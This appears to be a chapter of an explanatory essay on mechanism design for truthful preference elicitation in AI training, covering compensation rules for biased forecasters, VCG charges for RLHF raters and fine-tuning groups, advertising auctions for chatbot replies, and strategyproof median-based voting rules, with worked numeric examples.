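Suppose a manager knows next year's demand for a product, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Head office wants a budget equal to demand, the manager wants one that is 0.1 higher, and each side's loss is the squared distance from the budget it wants. If head office believed the manager's figures, the manager would add 0.1 to them. Head office would then subtract 0.1, the manager would add more, and head office could no longer learn demand precisely from the figures.

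The manager can still credibly say "low" for demand below 0.3 and "high" for anything above it. Head office responds with budgets of 0.15 and 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. When demand is exactly 0.3, the manager wants 0.4, which is equally far from both budgets. The manager prefers the smaller budget when demand is lower and the larger one when it is higher, so lying never helps. With a bias of 0.05, the manager could credibly distinguish three ranges. With a bias of 0.25 or more, head office should ignore whatever the manager says.

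### The mayor and the forecaster

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, describes a mayor who must choose between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain, but the forecaster is related to the hall's owner and benefits if the mayor books the hall. Without payments, the mayor can't trust a forecaster who wants the hall booked in any weather, because that forecaster would always give whichever forecast led to the booking.

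Suppose the mayor books the hall if the forecast chance of rain is at least 50%, and the booking is worth 0.05 to the forecaster. The mayor pays the forecaster a fixed fee minus the quadratic loss. The table shows the payoffs, excluding the fee, for a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 40%.

| Report | Expected quadratic loss | Benefit from the hall | Total without a deduction | Total with a deduction of 0.05 |
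|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.24 | 0 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.20 | −0.25 |

The lie costs the expert 0.01 and gains them 0.05. Lying is profitable for an expert with any belief between about 28% and 50%. If the mayor deducts 0.05 from the fee whenever the mayor books the hall, the lie still costs 0.01 but gains nothing. The mayor also makes this deduction when an honest forecast of 70% leads to the booking, so it is not a fine for lying.

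Boutilier calls such a payment a compensation rule, and proved that it makes honesty the best policy exactly when

payment = proper score − expert's benefit from the decision taken.

The payment is a proper score minus the expert's benefit, so the payment and the benefit add up to the proper score. Conversely, if honest forecasting is the expert's best choice under some payment, then the sum of that payment and the benefit rewards honest forecasts and is therefore a proper score.

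The simplest such rule pays the expert the difference in value, to them, between their favourite decision and the actual one. The forecaster would receive 0.05 if the ceremony took place in the park and nothing if it moved to the hall. They would then end up with 0.05 whatever they reported, so they would have no reason to lie but also no reason to be honest. Adding a quadratic score gives them a reason to be honest.

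The fee must also be large enough that the expert is willing to take part. Boutilier's weaker condition is that an honest expert never expects a negative payment. The stronger one is that an honest expert does at least as well as if they had stayed silent and the mayor had made the decision they prefer. In the example, a fee of 0.30 satisfies both. If the mayor booked the hall only at 80%, a fee of 0.25 would satisfy the weaker condition, but the stronger one would still require 0.30. Boutilier advises decision makers to consult experts whose interests match their own, whose stakes are small, or whose jobs require them to give forecasts.

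The mayor can promise to deduct whatever the forecaster gains from the decision, without revealing the 50% threshold. The forecaster only needs to be able to check the decision afterwards. Keeping the threshold secret without the deduction would reduce the temptation to lie, but a forecaster who guessed that the threshold was close to their honest estimate would still exaggerate.

The mayor needs to know the forecaster's stake. If the mayor knows each benefit to within δ and always uses the same point in the range, such as the midpoint, the forecaster can gain at most δ by lying. If the estimates fall at different points in their ranges, the limit is 2δ. A lie of size d loses the forecaster d² under the quadratic score, so a forecaster who can gain at most δ will lie by at most √δ. For example, if the stake is between 0.03 and 0.07, δ is 0.04 and the forecaster will exaggerate by at most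 0.2. If the mayor deducts 0.05, the estimate is wrong by at most 0.02, and the most the forecaster will exaggerate falls to about 0.14.

Such lies do limited harm. A lie matters only if it moves the forecast across the threshold, and the mayor is nearly indifferent between the park and the hall when the forecast is close to the threshold. Boutilier therefore suggests scores that penalise errors most sharply near the threshold, especially where a wrong decision would do a lot of harm.

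In some forecasting markets, each expert pays the previous one for the right to revise the forecast, so the organiser pays only the last. Boutilier found that this saving disappears when the experts care about the decision. In general, the organiser then has to subsidise the market in proportion to the number of experts.

### Charging people for the loss they cause others

A developer seldom knows how much a rater would give for a blunter chatbot, and asking invites exaggeration. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments, named after three economists who developed the idea between 1961 and 1973, make an honest answer the best one. The procedure has three steps:

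1. Each participant reports how much every possible result is worth to them in money.
2. The system chooses the result with the highest total value.
3. Each participant pays the loss they cause the others, which is the highest total the others could have had without that participant, minus the others' total under the chosen result.

In the earlier example, Rater 1 values only brevity (1, 0), and Rater 2 values only warmth (0, 1). Rater 1 can make the model give the terse answer instead of the balanced one by claiming values of (1, −1).

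| Rater 1's report | Answer chosen | Rater 1's true reward | Rater 2's reward | Rater 1's payment | Rater 1's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), honest | Balanced | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (1, −1) | Terse | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Without Rater 1, the developer would choose the balanced answer, which gives Rater 2 a reward of 1/2. The lie eliminates that reward, so Rater 1 pays 1/2 for a change worth only 1/4.

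Honesty is best in general because a participant's net gain equals

own true value + others' reported value − a number the participant cannot affect.

The system chooses the result with the highest sum of everyone's reported values. If a participant reports honestly, this is the sum they want to maximise, so no lie can leave them better off. This holds whatever the others report, so the mechanism is strategyproof for people who value money and the result in this way.

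Honest participants may also have to pay. Without Rater 2, the developer would choose the terse answer, which gives Rater 1 a reward of 3/4. Rater 2's honest report reduces that reward to 1/2, so Rater 2 pays 1/4.

A VCG charge applies to the round in which the rater exaggerates, so unlike a loss of future weight, it works equally well on a rater whose contract is about to end.

### Opinions instead of values

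Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, apply the same idea to raters who divide 100% between the possible answers. In their example, one rater gives the first of two answers 60% and everyone else gives it 20%. The system takes the lowest percentage given to each answer and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If everyone reports honestly, the first answer gets 33%. If the dissenting rater claims 87%, the first answer gets exactly the 60% that this rater wants.

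Park and colleagues assume that a rater's loss is the distance between their true opinion and the pooled one. The system chooses the pooled opinion with the smallest total distance and charges each rater for the extra distance they impose on the others. They prove that honesty is then always best for each rater. They also prove that several standard ways of pooling probabilities, including the geometric average, minimise the total distance for a suitable measure of distance, so the right charges make honesty best under those methods too.

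The calculation is simplest for squared distances, because the plain average then gives the smallest total. Ana, Ben and Cleo want a bluntness of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The table shows what Ana loses if the other two are honest.

| Ana's report | Result | Squared distance from Ana's ideal point | Ana's charge | Ana's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (honest) | 0.500 | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0.135 |
| 0 | 0.433 | 0.054 | 0.094 | 0.148 |

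The charge makes exaggeration unprofitable under an averaging rule that otherwise encourages it. But the developer must assume how much a given distance matters to each rater. If Ana cared ten times as much about bluntness as the formula assumes, reporting 0 would reduce her total loss from 0.945 to 0.638, and she would exaggerate despite the charge. The developer wouldn't need this assumption in the VCG procedure, because raters report how much they care in step 1.

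Park and colleagues tested their methods for learning and combining different raters' preferences on summaries of Reddit posts, but did not test the charges.

### Payments for fine-tuning a model

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a platform that trains one language model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialisms. Each group submits a reward model and says how many members it has. The platform chooses the language model that maximises total reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

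Sun and colleagues first show that a group can gain by lying if the platform charges nothing. If the group likes some answers more than others but gives even its least favourite a value above zero, it can gain by understating that value, whatever the others report, because the trained model will then produce that answer less often. If the lowest value is already zero, the group cannot understate it, but they prove that it can gain from a different lie under conditions they consider very likely.

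Because of the penalty, the platform no longer maximises a plain sum of the groups' values, so the ordinary VCG charge doesn't apply. Sun and colleagues therefore count the penalty together with the other groups' values when they calculate each group's charge. Each group then does best by reporting both its preferences and its size honestly, and no honest group pays more than the model is worth to it. The method needs an objective that adds up the groups' values, so it does not cover a developer who maximises the reward of whoever is worst off.

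The platform has little choice of payment rule. Sun and colleagues proved that, for the usual kinds of penalty, any other rule that makes honesty the group's best strategy under the same training objective can differ from theirs only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report.

The guarantee weakens gradually if the platform measures preferences imperfectly. If every measured reward is within ε of the reported one, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by lying. With an error of 0.01, a group of five can gain at most 0.1, while the model can be worth up to 5 to the group.

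Calculating the charges takes a lot of computation. To find out how much one group's participation harms the others, the platform has to train the model it would have chosen without that group, so ten groups require ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The platform can compare the final model with versions it saved during training, which takes almost no extra computation but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Or it can stop each extra run early, which preserves honesty but may produce negative charges, meaning the platform pays a group. The second shortcut still requires a separate run for each participant, so it would be impractical with thousands of raters.

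Sun and colleagues also tested the payments on the language model Llama-2 7B. In one task, one group wanted a harmless assistant and the other a funny one. In the second, one group wanted good summaries and the other faithful ones. For each task, the researchers trained a model for each goal, blended the two into a set of hybrids, and let the mechanism choose among them. A group could exaggerate its size or claim to dislike what the other group liked, much as Rater 1 did. Either lie got the group a model it preferred, but once the charges were included, the group did best in every case by reporting honestly.

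The theorem guarantees that the charges work when the mechanism chooses the best model in a fixed set, so their success was expected. It is more informative that such simple lies worked on a real language model without the charges. The experiment used reward models in place of the groups, so it doesn't show how people would respond to the charges.

### When the system cannot find the best result

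VCG payments make honesty the best strategy only if the system chooses the result with the highest total. If it uses a shortcut that sometimes misses that result, a participant may gain by misreporting so that the shortcut finds a better one.

*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) presents MOSAIC, an auction designed to avoid this problem. Advertisers pay to influence a chatbot's reply to a user's question. The platform generates a small set of candidate replies and draws one at random. A reply is more likely to be drawn the more the advertisers value it and the more likely the platform's ordinary chatbot would have been to give it. MOSAIC uses a different payment formula, which the economist Jean-Charles Rochet developed in 1987. It makes honesty the best strategy for advertisers with any number of candidates, even if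 the best possible reply is not among them.

Suppose the platform would mention a music school with probability 0.1 if the school didn't bid, and a mention is worth 2 to the school. The table uses MOSAIC's formula with equal weight on the advertisers' interests and on staying close to the ordinary chatbot.

| Value the school claims | Probability of a mention | Average payment | School's true net value |
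|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (honest) | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 1.58 | 0.13 |

The honest bid leaves the school with more than the 0.2 it would get without bidding. Exaggeration nearly doubles the probability of a mention but almost quadruples the payment.

MOSAIC cannot guarantee every advertiser a net value of at least zero, because an advertiser can dislike the chosen reply whether or not it bids. Soumalias and colleagues guarantee this only for advertisers that don't dislike any of the candidate replies. In 1,250 simulated auctions, based on 50 questions with two invented advertisers each, 20 candidate replies were enough to come close to the best possible distribution of replies. The user doesn't take part in the auction, so only the weight that the platform gives to its ordinary chatbot protects the user's interests.

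*Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) also extends VCG to advertising content that several parties help to shape. It rules out RLHF because a platform cannot retrain its model for every query.

### Payments in repeated rounds

Hao and Duan object that payment schemes for fine-tuning mostly cover a single round of feedback, and that paying mobile users for each query would be costly. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025) weakened the first objection by developing a version for many rounds in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*. Their version also doesn't require people to put a price on every result. Participants only choose the better of two options, as raters do in RLHF, and the organiser estimates their values from these choices.

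The organiser first asks a batch of questions and pays a fixed amount for each, whatever the answer. It then uses the estimates from those answers for a number of rounds, asks another batch, and uses the improved estimates for longer. Over T rounds, the most a participant can gain by lying grows roughly as T^(2/3). The possible gain per round therefore falls by a factor of about ten when there are a thousand times as many rounds.

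Landolt and colleagues tested the version with a single batch of questions on a simulated electricity market, in which households accept less comfortable room temperatures for money. When the organiser paid households their stated costs, a household could gain up to 0.22 by overstating them. Under VCG payments, the same lies gained at most 0.03. The proof for many rounds assumes that each participant's costs never change. That is more plausible for heating than for opinions about a chatbot that the developer keeps retraining.

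Bergemann and Välimäki's *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (2010) allows people's values to change as they learn. In each period, participants report their current values and pay for the loss that their presence in that period causes the others, including losses in later periods. If a rater's report leads the developer to release a model that makes the other raters worse off by a total of 0.1 a week, and the developer keeps that model for four weeks, the rater pays 0.4. Reporting honestly is each person's best choice in every period if the others are honest and people's private information develops independently. A rater who is about to leave has no reason to exaggerate, because the charge includes losses that occur after they leave.

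### Wages, refunds and unequal charges

Raters normally expect to be paid, so a developer can pay each one a fixed fee and subtract the charge from it. This leaves the incentives unchanged as long as the fee doesn't depend on the rater's own report. In the two-rater example, a fee of 1/2 would ensure that neither rater owed money. Park and colleagues propose that companies could apply the charge as a negative payment, or that a government regulating AI could impose it as a tax.

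However, the fee may have to be very large. Suppose a rater's choices make a chatbot worse for 100 million users by a hundredth of a cent each. The total loss is $10,000, which may be more than the rater earns from the whole job. A fee based only on losses to the other raters will be much smaller, but it will protect the raters' interests and not the users'.

Other schemes pay raters based on how their answers relate to other raters' answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists several that can encourage honest opinions when nobody can observe a right answer. These schemes assume that raters care about the payment, so a rater with a large enough stake in the result could still gain by lying.

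VCG charges are highest for people with unusual preferences. When Ana, Ben and Cleo are all honest, Ana pays 0.045, Ben 0.005 and Cleo 0.080. Cleo pays 16 times as much as Ben because her preference is further from the others'. On a panel meant to represent the population, members of a minority would pay the most to have their preferences counted.

The charges also treat a dollar as worth the same to everyone. If two raters care equally about bluntness, but one can easily afford to pay $100 for it and the other only $10, the first rater's preference gets ten times the weight. This is a smaller problem for the hospitals or the advertisers, because an organisation can reasonably express its interests in money. Coyne argued that a panel has authority because it represents the public, and selling influence to its members would undermine that claim.

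Another problem is that the developer profits from the members' disagreement if it keeps the 0.13 that Ana, Ben and Cleo pay in total. Returning the money in equal shares would weaken the incentive to report honestly, because a member who exaggerated would get back part of their own charge. In this example, the developer can solve the problem by refunding each member one sixth of the squared difference between the other two members' reports. Ana gets back 0.042, Ben 0.082 and Cleo 0.007, which adds up to 0.13. Members can't influence their own refunds, so they still do best by reporting honestly.

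This works because the losses are squared distances and there are at least three members. In the 1970s, the economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that no such refund rule can balance the budget for every kind of preference. Landolt and colleagues' mechanism pays the participants, so it can leave the organiser with a deficit, and they list the unbalanced budget among its limitations.

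### Groups that exaggerate together

VCG payments protect against one person lying alone, but not against a group lying together. Suppose three raters would each pay 1 for the balanced answer and two would each pay 1 for the terse one. If everyone is honest, the balanced answer wins 3 to 2.

If one of the two supporters of the terse answer claims a value of 10, the terse answer wins by 11 to 3. That supporter has changed the result and must pay 2 for a gain worth 1. If both claim 10, the terse answer wins by 20 to 3, and it would still win by 10 to 3 if either supporter were removed. Neither pays anything because neither changed the result alone, although together they overruled the majority.

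One person with two accounts can use the same trick. Sun and colleagues' guarantee covers a group that exaggerates its size, but not one that registers as two groups and exaggerates through both. The platform can check the identities of a few hospitals more easily than those of anonymous website visitors, but two hospitals with similar interests could still make such an agreement privately.

### When one person's information changes another's values

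VCG also assumes that people can judge what each result is worth to them without learning what the other participants know. This is reasonable for questions of taste, such as bluntness, but the assumption fails if one rater has information that others need to make that judgment.

Suppose a chatbot can either recommend a drug or say nothing about it. Rater 1 gains 0.3 if the chatbot recommends the drug, because they own shares in the manufacturer. Rater 2 gains 1 from a recommendation with the correct dosage and loses 1 from one with the wrong dosage. Rater 1 knows whether the recommended dosage is correct, but Rater 2 doesn't. The chatbot should therefore recommend the drug only if the dosage is correct.

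If the dosage is wrong, Rater 1 can claim that it is correct. The system then calculates that the recommendation benefits Rater 2 and charges Rater 1 nothing. No other payment based only on the raters' reports can solve the problem. Rater 1's profit from the recommendation is the same whether the dosage is right or wrong, so any given report is equally worth making in either case.

Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) proved in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* that when each person's private information has several parts, such as a stake and a fact, truthful mechanisms that always choose the best result for the group exist only in exceptional cases. One exception is when nobody's information affects anyone else's values, as VCG assumes.

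The mayor doesn't face this problem, because they know the forecaster's stake and can later see whether it rained. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, 2024) applies the same principle when people's stakes are private. The system still chooses the result from the reports, but waits for new data before it calculates the payments. In the example, the new data would show that the dosage was wrong and that Rater 2 had lost 1. Rater 1 would then have to pay 1 for a gain of 0.3.

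In 2004, the economist Claudio Mezzetti had proposed asking participants afterwards how much they gained or lost. Bergemann and colleagues point out that participants may not know this, and that they have no positive reason to answer honestly because their answers don't affect their own payments. Using data that the platform already collects avoids both problems.

The data don't have to reveal the truth exactly. If people's gains and losses are proportional to the unknown quantity, an estimate that is right on average is enough to make honesty each person's best strategy, provided the others are honest. In other cases, the possible gain from lying shrinks towards zero as the data become more accurate. Online advertising already uses a simple version of these payments, in which advertisers pay only when someone clicks.

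For chatbots, Bergemann and colleagues suggest estimating users' gains from clicks on links, follow-up questions and time spent on a reply. Such data can be systematically misleading. If users spend longer with a chatbot that flatters them, the system will count the extra time as a gain for them, and a rater who promoted flattery will pay too little.

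## Voting rules that need no payments

A developer can let raters vote without charging them for influence, as in an ordinary election, but for choices in general no satisfactory voting rule is strategyproof, meaning that raters always do best by being honest. The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that a voting rule is strategyproof only if it always picks the favourite of one fixed person, a dictator, or never lets more than two options win.

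The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that take each person's ranking of the options and pick one winner without randomness. It assumes that people may hold any ranking. One exception is dictatorship, because a dictator has no reason to lie. The other is a choice between two options, because voting for the one you like less can only hurt you. With three options, a voter can gain by misplacing one that cannot win, as the two cautious raters did when they chose the muddled answer over the direct one.

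Adding chance to a voting rule helps only a little. In 1978 Gibbard extended the result to rules that turn people's ballots into a lottery over the options. When the ballots are rankings, such a rule is strategyproof only if it amounts to a random draw among simpler rules, each of which either follows one person's ballot or chooses between a fixed pair of options. For example, a developer could pick one rater at random and use that rater's favourite answer, which is called random dictatorship. The developer could also pick two answers at random and let the raters vote between them, but everyone might dislike both. If the rule must choose an answer whenever every rater ranks it first, only random dictatorship is left.

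### One ideal point on a line

Many questions rule out some rankings of the outcomes. A rater who wants a bluntness of 0.2 will normally prefer 0.4 to 0.9. If everyone's preferences are single-peaked in this way, the theorem no longer applies, and the median of the reports is strategyproof.

Ana, Ben and Cleo want 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, so the median is 0.4 if all three report honestly. Cleo wants a higher number, but the median stays at 0.4 if she reports anything above that, and moves further from 0.9 if she reports less. Ana, likewise, can only raise the median, which takes it further from 0.2. Ben already has what he wants. Whatever the numbers, and whether or not the others are honest, someone who misreports can only leave the median unchanged or move it further from their own ideal point.

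The median also resists manipulation by groups, unlike the payments that let two raters overrule three by exaggerating together. To lower the result, a majority must report something lower. That majority must include at least one person who wanted the current result or a higher one, and this person would get a worse result by joining.

With an even number of people there are two middle reports, and averaging them lets people gain by exaggerating again. If Ben leaves, the midpoint between Ana and Cleo is 0.55, and Ana can lower it to 0.45 by reporting 0. Moulin's rules avoid this by taking the median of the reports and a set of fixed numbers together. With n people and n − 1 fixed numbers, there is always a single middle value. Moulin also proved that these are the only strategyproof rules that use only people's ideal points, treat everyone alike and never produce a result that everyone would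 want to move in the same direction.

The fixed numbers give the designer a good deal of freedom, as the table shows for Ana, Ben and Cleo.

| Fixed numbers | Result | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.4 | The ordinary median |
| 0 and 0 | 0.2 | The lowest report wins |
| 1/3 and 2/3 | 0.4 | The result that averaging reaches once everyone exaggerates |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | The result stays at 0.5 unless all three want to move it the same way |

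A developer who wants to protect a default setting could use the last rule without giving anyone a reason to lie.

### Several features at once

A chatbot's answers can also vary in length and warmth. The simplest extension is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median separately for each feature. It is strategyproof if the level a rater wants of one feature doesn't depend on the levels of the others. Kim and Roush proved in 1984 that, for decisions with two features, the only strategyproof rules that treat everyone alike and respond smoothly to the reports are coordinate-wise medians, with or without fixed numbers added to the reports. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) cites this proof.

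The coordinate-wise median can produce a result that makes no sense as a whole. Suppose three raters divide a training budget between maths, coding and writing, and each wants to spend all of it on a different subject. The reports for each subject are 1, 0 and 0, so the median is 0 and the developer spends nothing. This result is a distance of 1 from each rater's ideal. If all three lied and reported an equal split, the rule would choose it, and each would be only 0.82 from their ideal. The coordinate-wise median therefore protects against one person lying alone but, unlike the ordinary median, not against a group lying together.

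The geometric median avoids the empty budget. It is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to the reports, which in this example is the equal split. El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare it to a tug of war in which every voter pulls the result towards their own report with the same force, regardless of distance. The result settles where the pulls cancel out.

A voter's pull on the geometric median doesn't depend on how far away their report is. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) notes that a voter who exaggerates by moving their report directly away from the median therefore leaves it where it was. But a voter can still gain by changing the direction of their pull.

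Suppose one rater reports (0, 0), and a second reports a point so far to the right that it always pulls the result due right. A third rater's ideal point is (0, 1.73). If the third rater reports it honestly, the result is (0.50, 0.87), which is 1 away from that ideal. If they report (0.25, 2.17) instead, the result is (0.75, 1.30), which is only 0.87 away.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that there is no general limit on how many times closer to their ideal point a voter can bring the result by lying. The largest gains arise when the other voters' opinions fall almost along a single line, as they might on a polarised issue, and the liar's ideal point is in a specific position. The liar's best report is then closer to that line than their true opinion is. If everyone reasons this way, the reports become more polarised than the opinions, which increases the incentive to lie. El-Mhamdi and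 colleagues warn that voters could end up ignoring every question except the most divisive one.

They also proved a more reassuring result for large groups. If voters' reports come independently from a smooth distribution over at least five features, the possible gain from lying approaches a limit that depends on how unevenly opinions are spread. They measure this unevenness by how strongly the voters' combined pull resists a small move of the result in each direction. If the resistance is equal in every direction, honesty is the best strategy in the limit. If it is four times as strong in one direction as in another, a lie may bring the result 1.25 times closer, and if it is a hundred times as strong, about five times closer.

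Developers could stretch or shrink some features before computing the geometric median, to weaken the pull along polarised ones. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that the right rescaling would remove the incentive to misreport in large groups, but they leave open whether such a rescaling always exists and how to find it.

### The worst case for strategyproof training

The chatbot's designers do not observe ideal points directly. Kleine Buening and colleagues study the whole process, from the raters' comparisons to the trained model. The developer fixes n pairs of answers in advance for each of k raters, who choose one answer from each pair. Each rater has private weights for an answer's features, as in the two-rater example. An honest rater scores answers with these weights and chooses the higher-scoring one with the probability that RLHF normally assumes. A strategic rater invents a different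 set of weights and makes all their choices as someone with those weights would.

The developer wants the model with the highest average reward across the raters. A rater can manipulate existing methods by pretending to dislike warmth, as the example of the balanced and terse answers showed. Another example shows how much damage one rater can do when the method maximises total reward.

Suppose ten raters each value accuracy at 0.1, and an eleventh values only mentions of a football club, at 1. Nobody cares about emoji.

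| | Accuracy | Football | Emoji | True total reward | Total if the eleventh rater claims to value only emoji, at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.99990 | 0 | 0 | 0.99990 | 0.99990 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.01 | 0.99995 |

The lie makes the developer choose answer B, which gains the eleventh rater 0.01 and reduces the total true reward by 99%. It works because the method adds up the weights it infers, so one rater who claims a strong preference can outweigh ten with mild ones. The lie also requires a feature that nobody cares about but on which the two answers differ.

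Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the highest possible total reward in the worst case, even with unlimited data.

The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each option becomes an answer with its own feature, so raters can hold any ranking of the answers. A rater's favourite is worth 1 to them, their second choice almost 1, and the rest almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would then be a strategyproof voting rule, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it must either make one rater a dictator or limit the outcome to two answers.

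Both possibilities can lead to a poor choice. Suppose the dictator's favourite is everyone else's last choice, and the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. With ten raters, the dictator's favourite is worth about 1 in total and the second choice is worth almost 10. If the method can choose only between two answers, the raters may all prefer a third answer and value those two at almost nothing.

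Adding randomness to the voting rule doesn't improve the bound. Suppose each of the ten raters has a different favourite, but all have the same second choice. The shared second choice is worth almost 10 in total, while each favourite is worth only about 1. A random dictator always picks a favourite. A method in which raters vote between two randomly drawn answers could pick the shared second choice, but if there are very many answers, it will rarely be drawn.

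If no answer has a negative reward for anyone, a random dictatorship with equal probabilities achieves at least 1/k of the reward from the best answer for the group. This is because each rater has a 1/k chance of getting their favourite answer, which is worth at least as much to them as the group's best answer. The theorem's bound therefore cannot be tightened in that case. The bound describes a worst case, where everyone likes a compromise nearly as much as their favourite but nobody ranks it first.

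### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

To escape the bound, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict what the model can do. They assume that its possible average feature levels form a hyperrectangle, a box with any number of dimensions, so the developer can set each feature anywhere in its range, whatever the levels of the others. For example, a chatbot could be as blunt as the developer likes at any level of warmth.

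The assumption excludes the elections in the proof, where each answer had its own feature, so producing one more often meant producing the others less often. It also excludes the choice between the balanced and terse answers, because the developer can't make the answer briefer without making it colder.

Inside a box, a developer who knows the weights should set each feature to its maximum if its weight is positive and to its minimum if its weight is negative, so only the sign of the weight matters. If the developer uses the median of the raters' weights, the sign is positive when more than half of the raters want more of the feature. The method then becomes a majority vote on each feature. A rater who claims to want more warmth ten times as strongly still has one vote, and the eleventh rater's claim to love emoji would count as one vote out of eleven.

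The developer doesn't know the weights and has to estimate them from noisy comparisons. The algorithm, called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs after the maximum likelihood estimates in its first step, works as follows:

1. For each rater separately, find the weights that make that rater's choices most likely.
2. Around each estimate, collect all the weights that are reasonably consistent with the rater's choices. This confidence set shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.
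3. Pick one candidate from each rater's set and take the median for each feature. Repeat this for every possible combination, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each model by its average reward under the possible median that is least favourable to it.
5. Choose the model with the highest score.

The pessimism in step 4 stops the developer from choosing a model whose apparent advantage comes from a poorly estimated weight. Suppose warmth ranges from −1 to 1 and its median weight could be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.3. In the worst case, full warmth scores −0.1 and full coldness scores −0.3, so the algorithm leaves warmth at zero.

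This caution also creates a small reason to exaggerate. Suppose one rater clearly wants more warmth and another clearly wants less, so the uncertain weight is the third rater's. If the third rater slightly prefers warmth but chooses the warmer answer more consistently than they would if they answered honestly, their whole confidence set may become positive, and the algorithm will then choose full warmth. The method would be exactly strategyproof if it used the exact weights, but it is only approximately strategyproof with estimated ones.

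The paper's first guarantee limits this incentive. With high probability, a rater can gain at most a constant times

κ √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where d is the number of features and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Four times as many comparisons per rater halve the limit. The factor κ (kappa) is larger if the rater's comparisons say little about some of the models that the developer might end up choosing. Raters can't change κ, because the developer chooses the pairs.

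The remaining incentive is fairly harmless. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if a rater has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, that strategy can overstate the strength of a preference but never reverse its direction. Overstatement makes the direction easier for the algorithm to identify, so their bound on the lost reward still holds.

That bound is the second guarantee. The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

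√(d log(k/δ) / k) + c k √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where c measures how well the comparisons cover the best model. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. Doubling the number of raters requires four times as many comparisons from each, and so eight times as many in total, to keep the second term roughly where it was.

Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the method converges to the best model as raters and comparisons increase. But this requires the median of the raters' weights to approach the average, which it does if opinions are spread symmetrically but may not if they are lopsided. Suppose 60 of 100 users slightly prefer that a college-admissions chatbot not mention grants for poorer students, giving this information a weight of −0.1, while the other 40 give it a weight of 1. The weights add up to 40 − 6 = 34, so the chatbot should mention the grants as often as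 possible. But the median is −0.1, so the algorithm makes the chatbot mention them as little as possible, and adding more users in the same proportions would not change this.

### Impacts and menus

Wojtowicz and colleagues set aside the problem of estimating people's preferences and ask which rules would be strategyproof if people reported them directly. In their model, the chatbot answers a series of questions, choosing between two possible answers to each with some probability. As in the work of Kleine Buening and colleagues, people's rewards are weighted sums of the answers' features. People report their weights.

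An impact vector summarises what a model does to people. For each question, the difference between the two answers' features (first minus second) is multiplied by the probability of the first answer minus one half. The average of these products over all questions is the model's impact vector. Multiplying each of a person's feature weights by the matching entry in the vector and adding the results gives that person's welfare compared with a model that tosses a coin.

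For example, the terse answer has 1/4 more brevity and 1/2 less warmth than the balanced one. A model that gives the terse answer 90% of the time has an impact of 0.4 × (1/4, −1/2), or (0.1, −0.2). Compared with a coin toss, Rater 1, who values only brevity, gains 0.1, and Rater 2, who values only warmth, loses 0.2. Welfare is a complicated function of a model's parameters but a simple sum over the model's impact, so Wojtowicz and colleagues can apply older results about voting.

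One of these results, adapted from a 1990 paper by Barberà and Peleg, describes every strategyproof rule. For each person, the other people's reports determine a menu of possible outcomes, and the rule always chooses that person's favourite from the menu. The person's own report cannot change what is on the menu.

The median of Ana's, Ben's and Cleo's reports works in this way.

| Person | Ideal point | Menu, given the others' reports | Favourite on the menu |
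|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Ben | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Cleo | 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 |

Under a plain average, Cleo could obtain any result from 0.2 to about 0.53. Her favourite of these is about 0.53, but she gets only 0.5 by reporting honestly, so the average is not strategyproof. Menus are harder to use for inventing rules, because one result has to be everybody's favourite from their own menu. Wojtowicz and colleagues say that finding all the strategyproof rules is a long-standing open problem when people can report how strongly they feel, even for lotteries over a few options.

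### Voting on one question at a time

They therefore study a narrower family of rules, in which people vote separately on each question the chatbot will face. Each vote counts only as support for one of two possible answers. The rule can follow the majority or select each answer with a probability equal to its share of the votes. It must meet only two conditions: an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely, and a unanimous vote always decides the question.

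Every rule in this family is strategyproof. A person's welfare is a sum over the questions, and their vote on one question affects only that question, so they do best to vote for the answer they prefer on each. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule out strategyproof voting between two options, and these rules break a large decision into many such votes. The box assumption of Kleine Buening and colleagues similarly splits a decision by feature.

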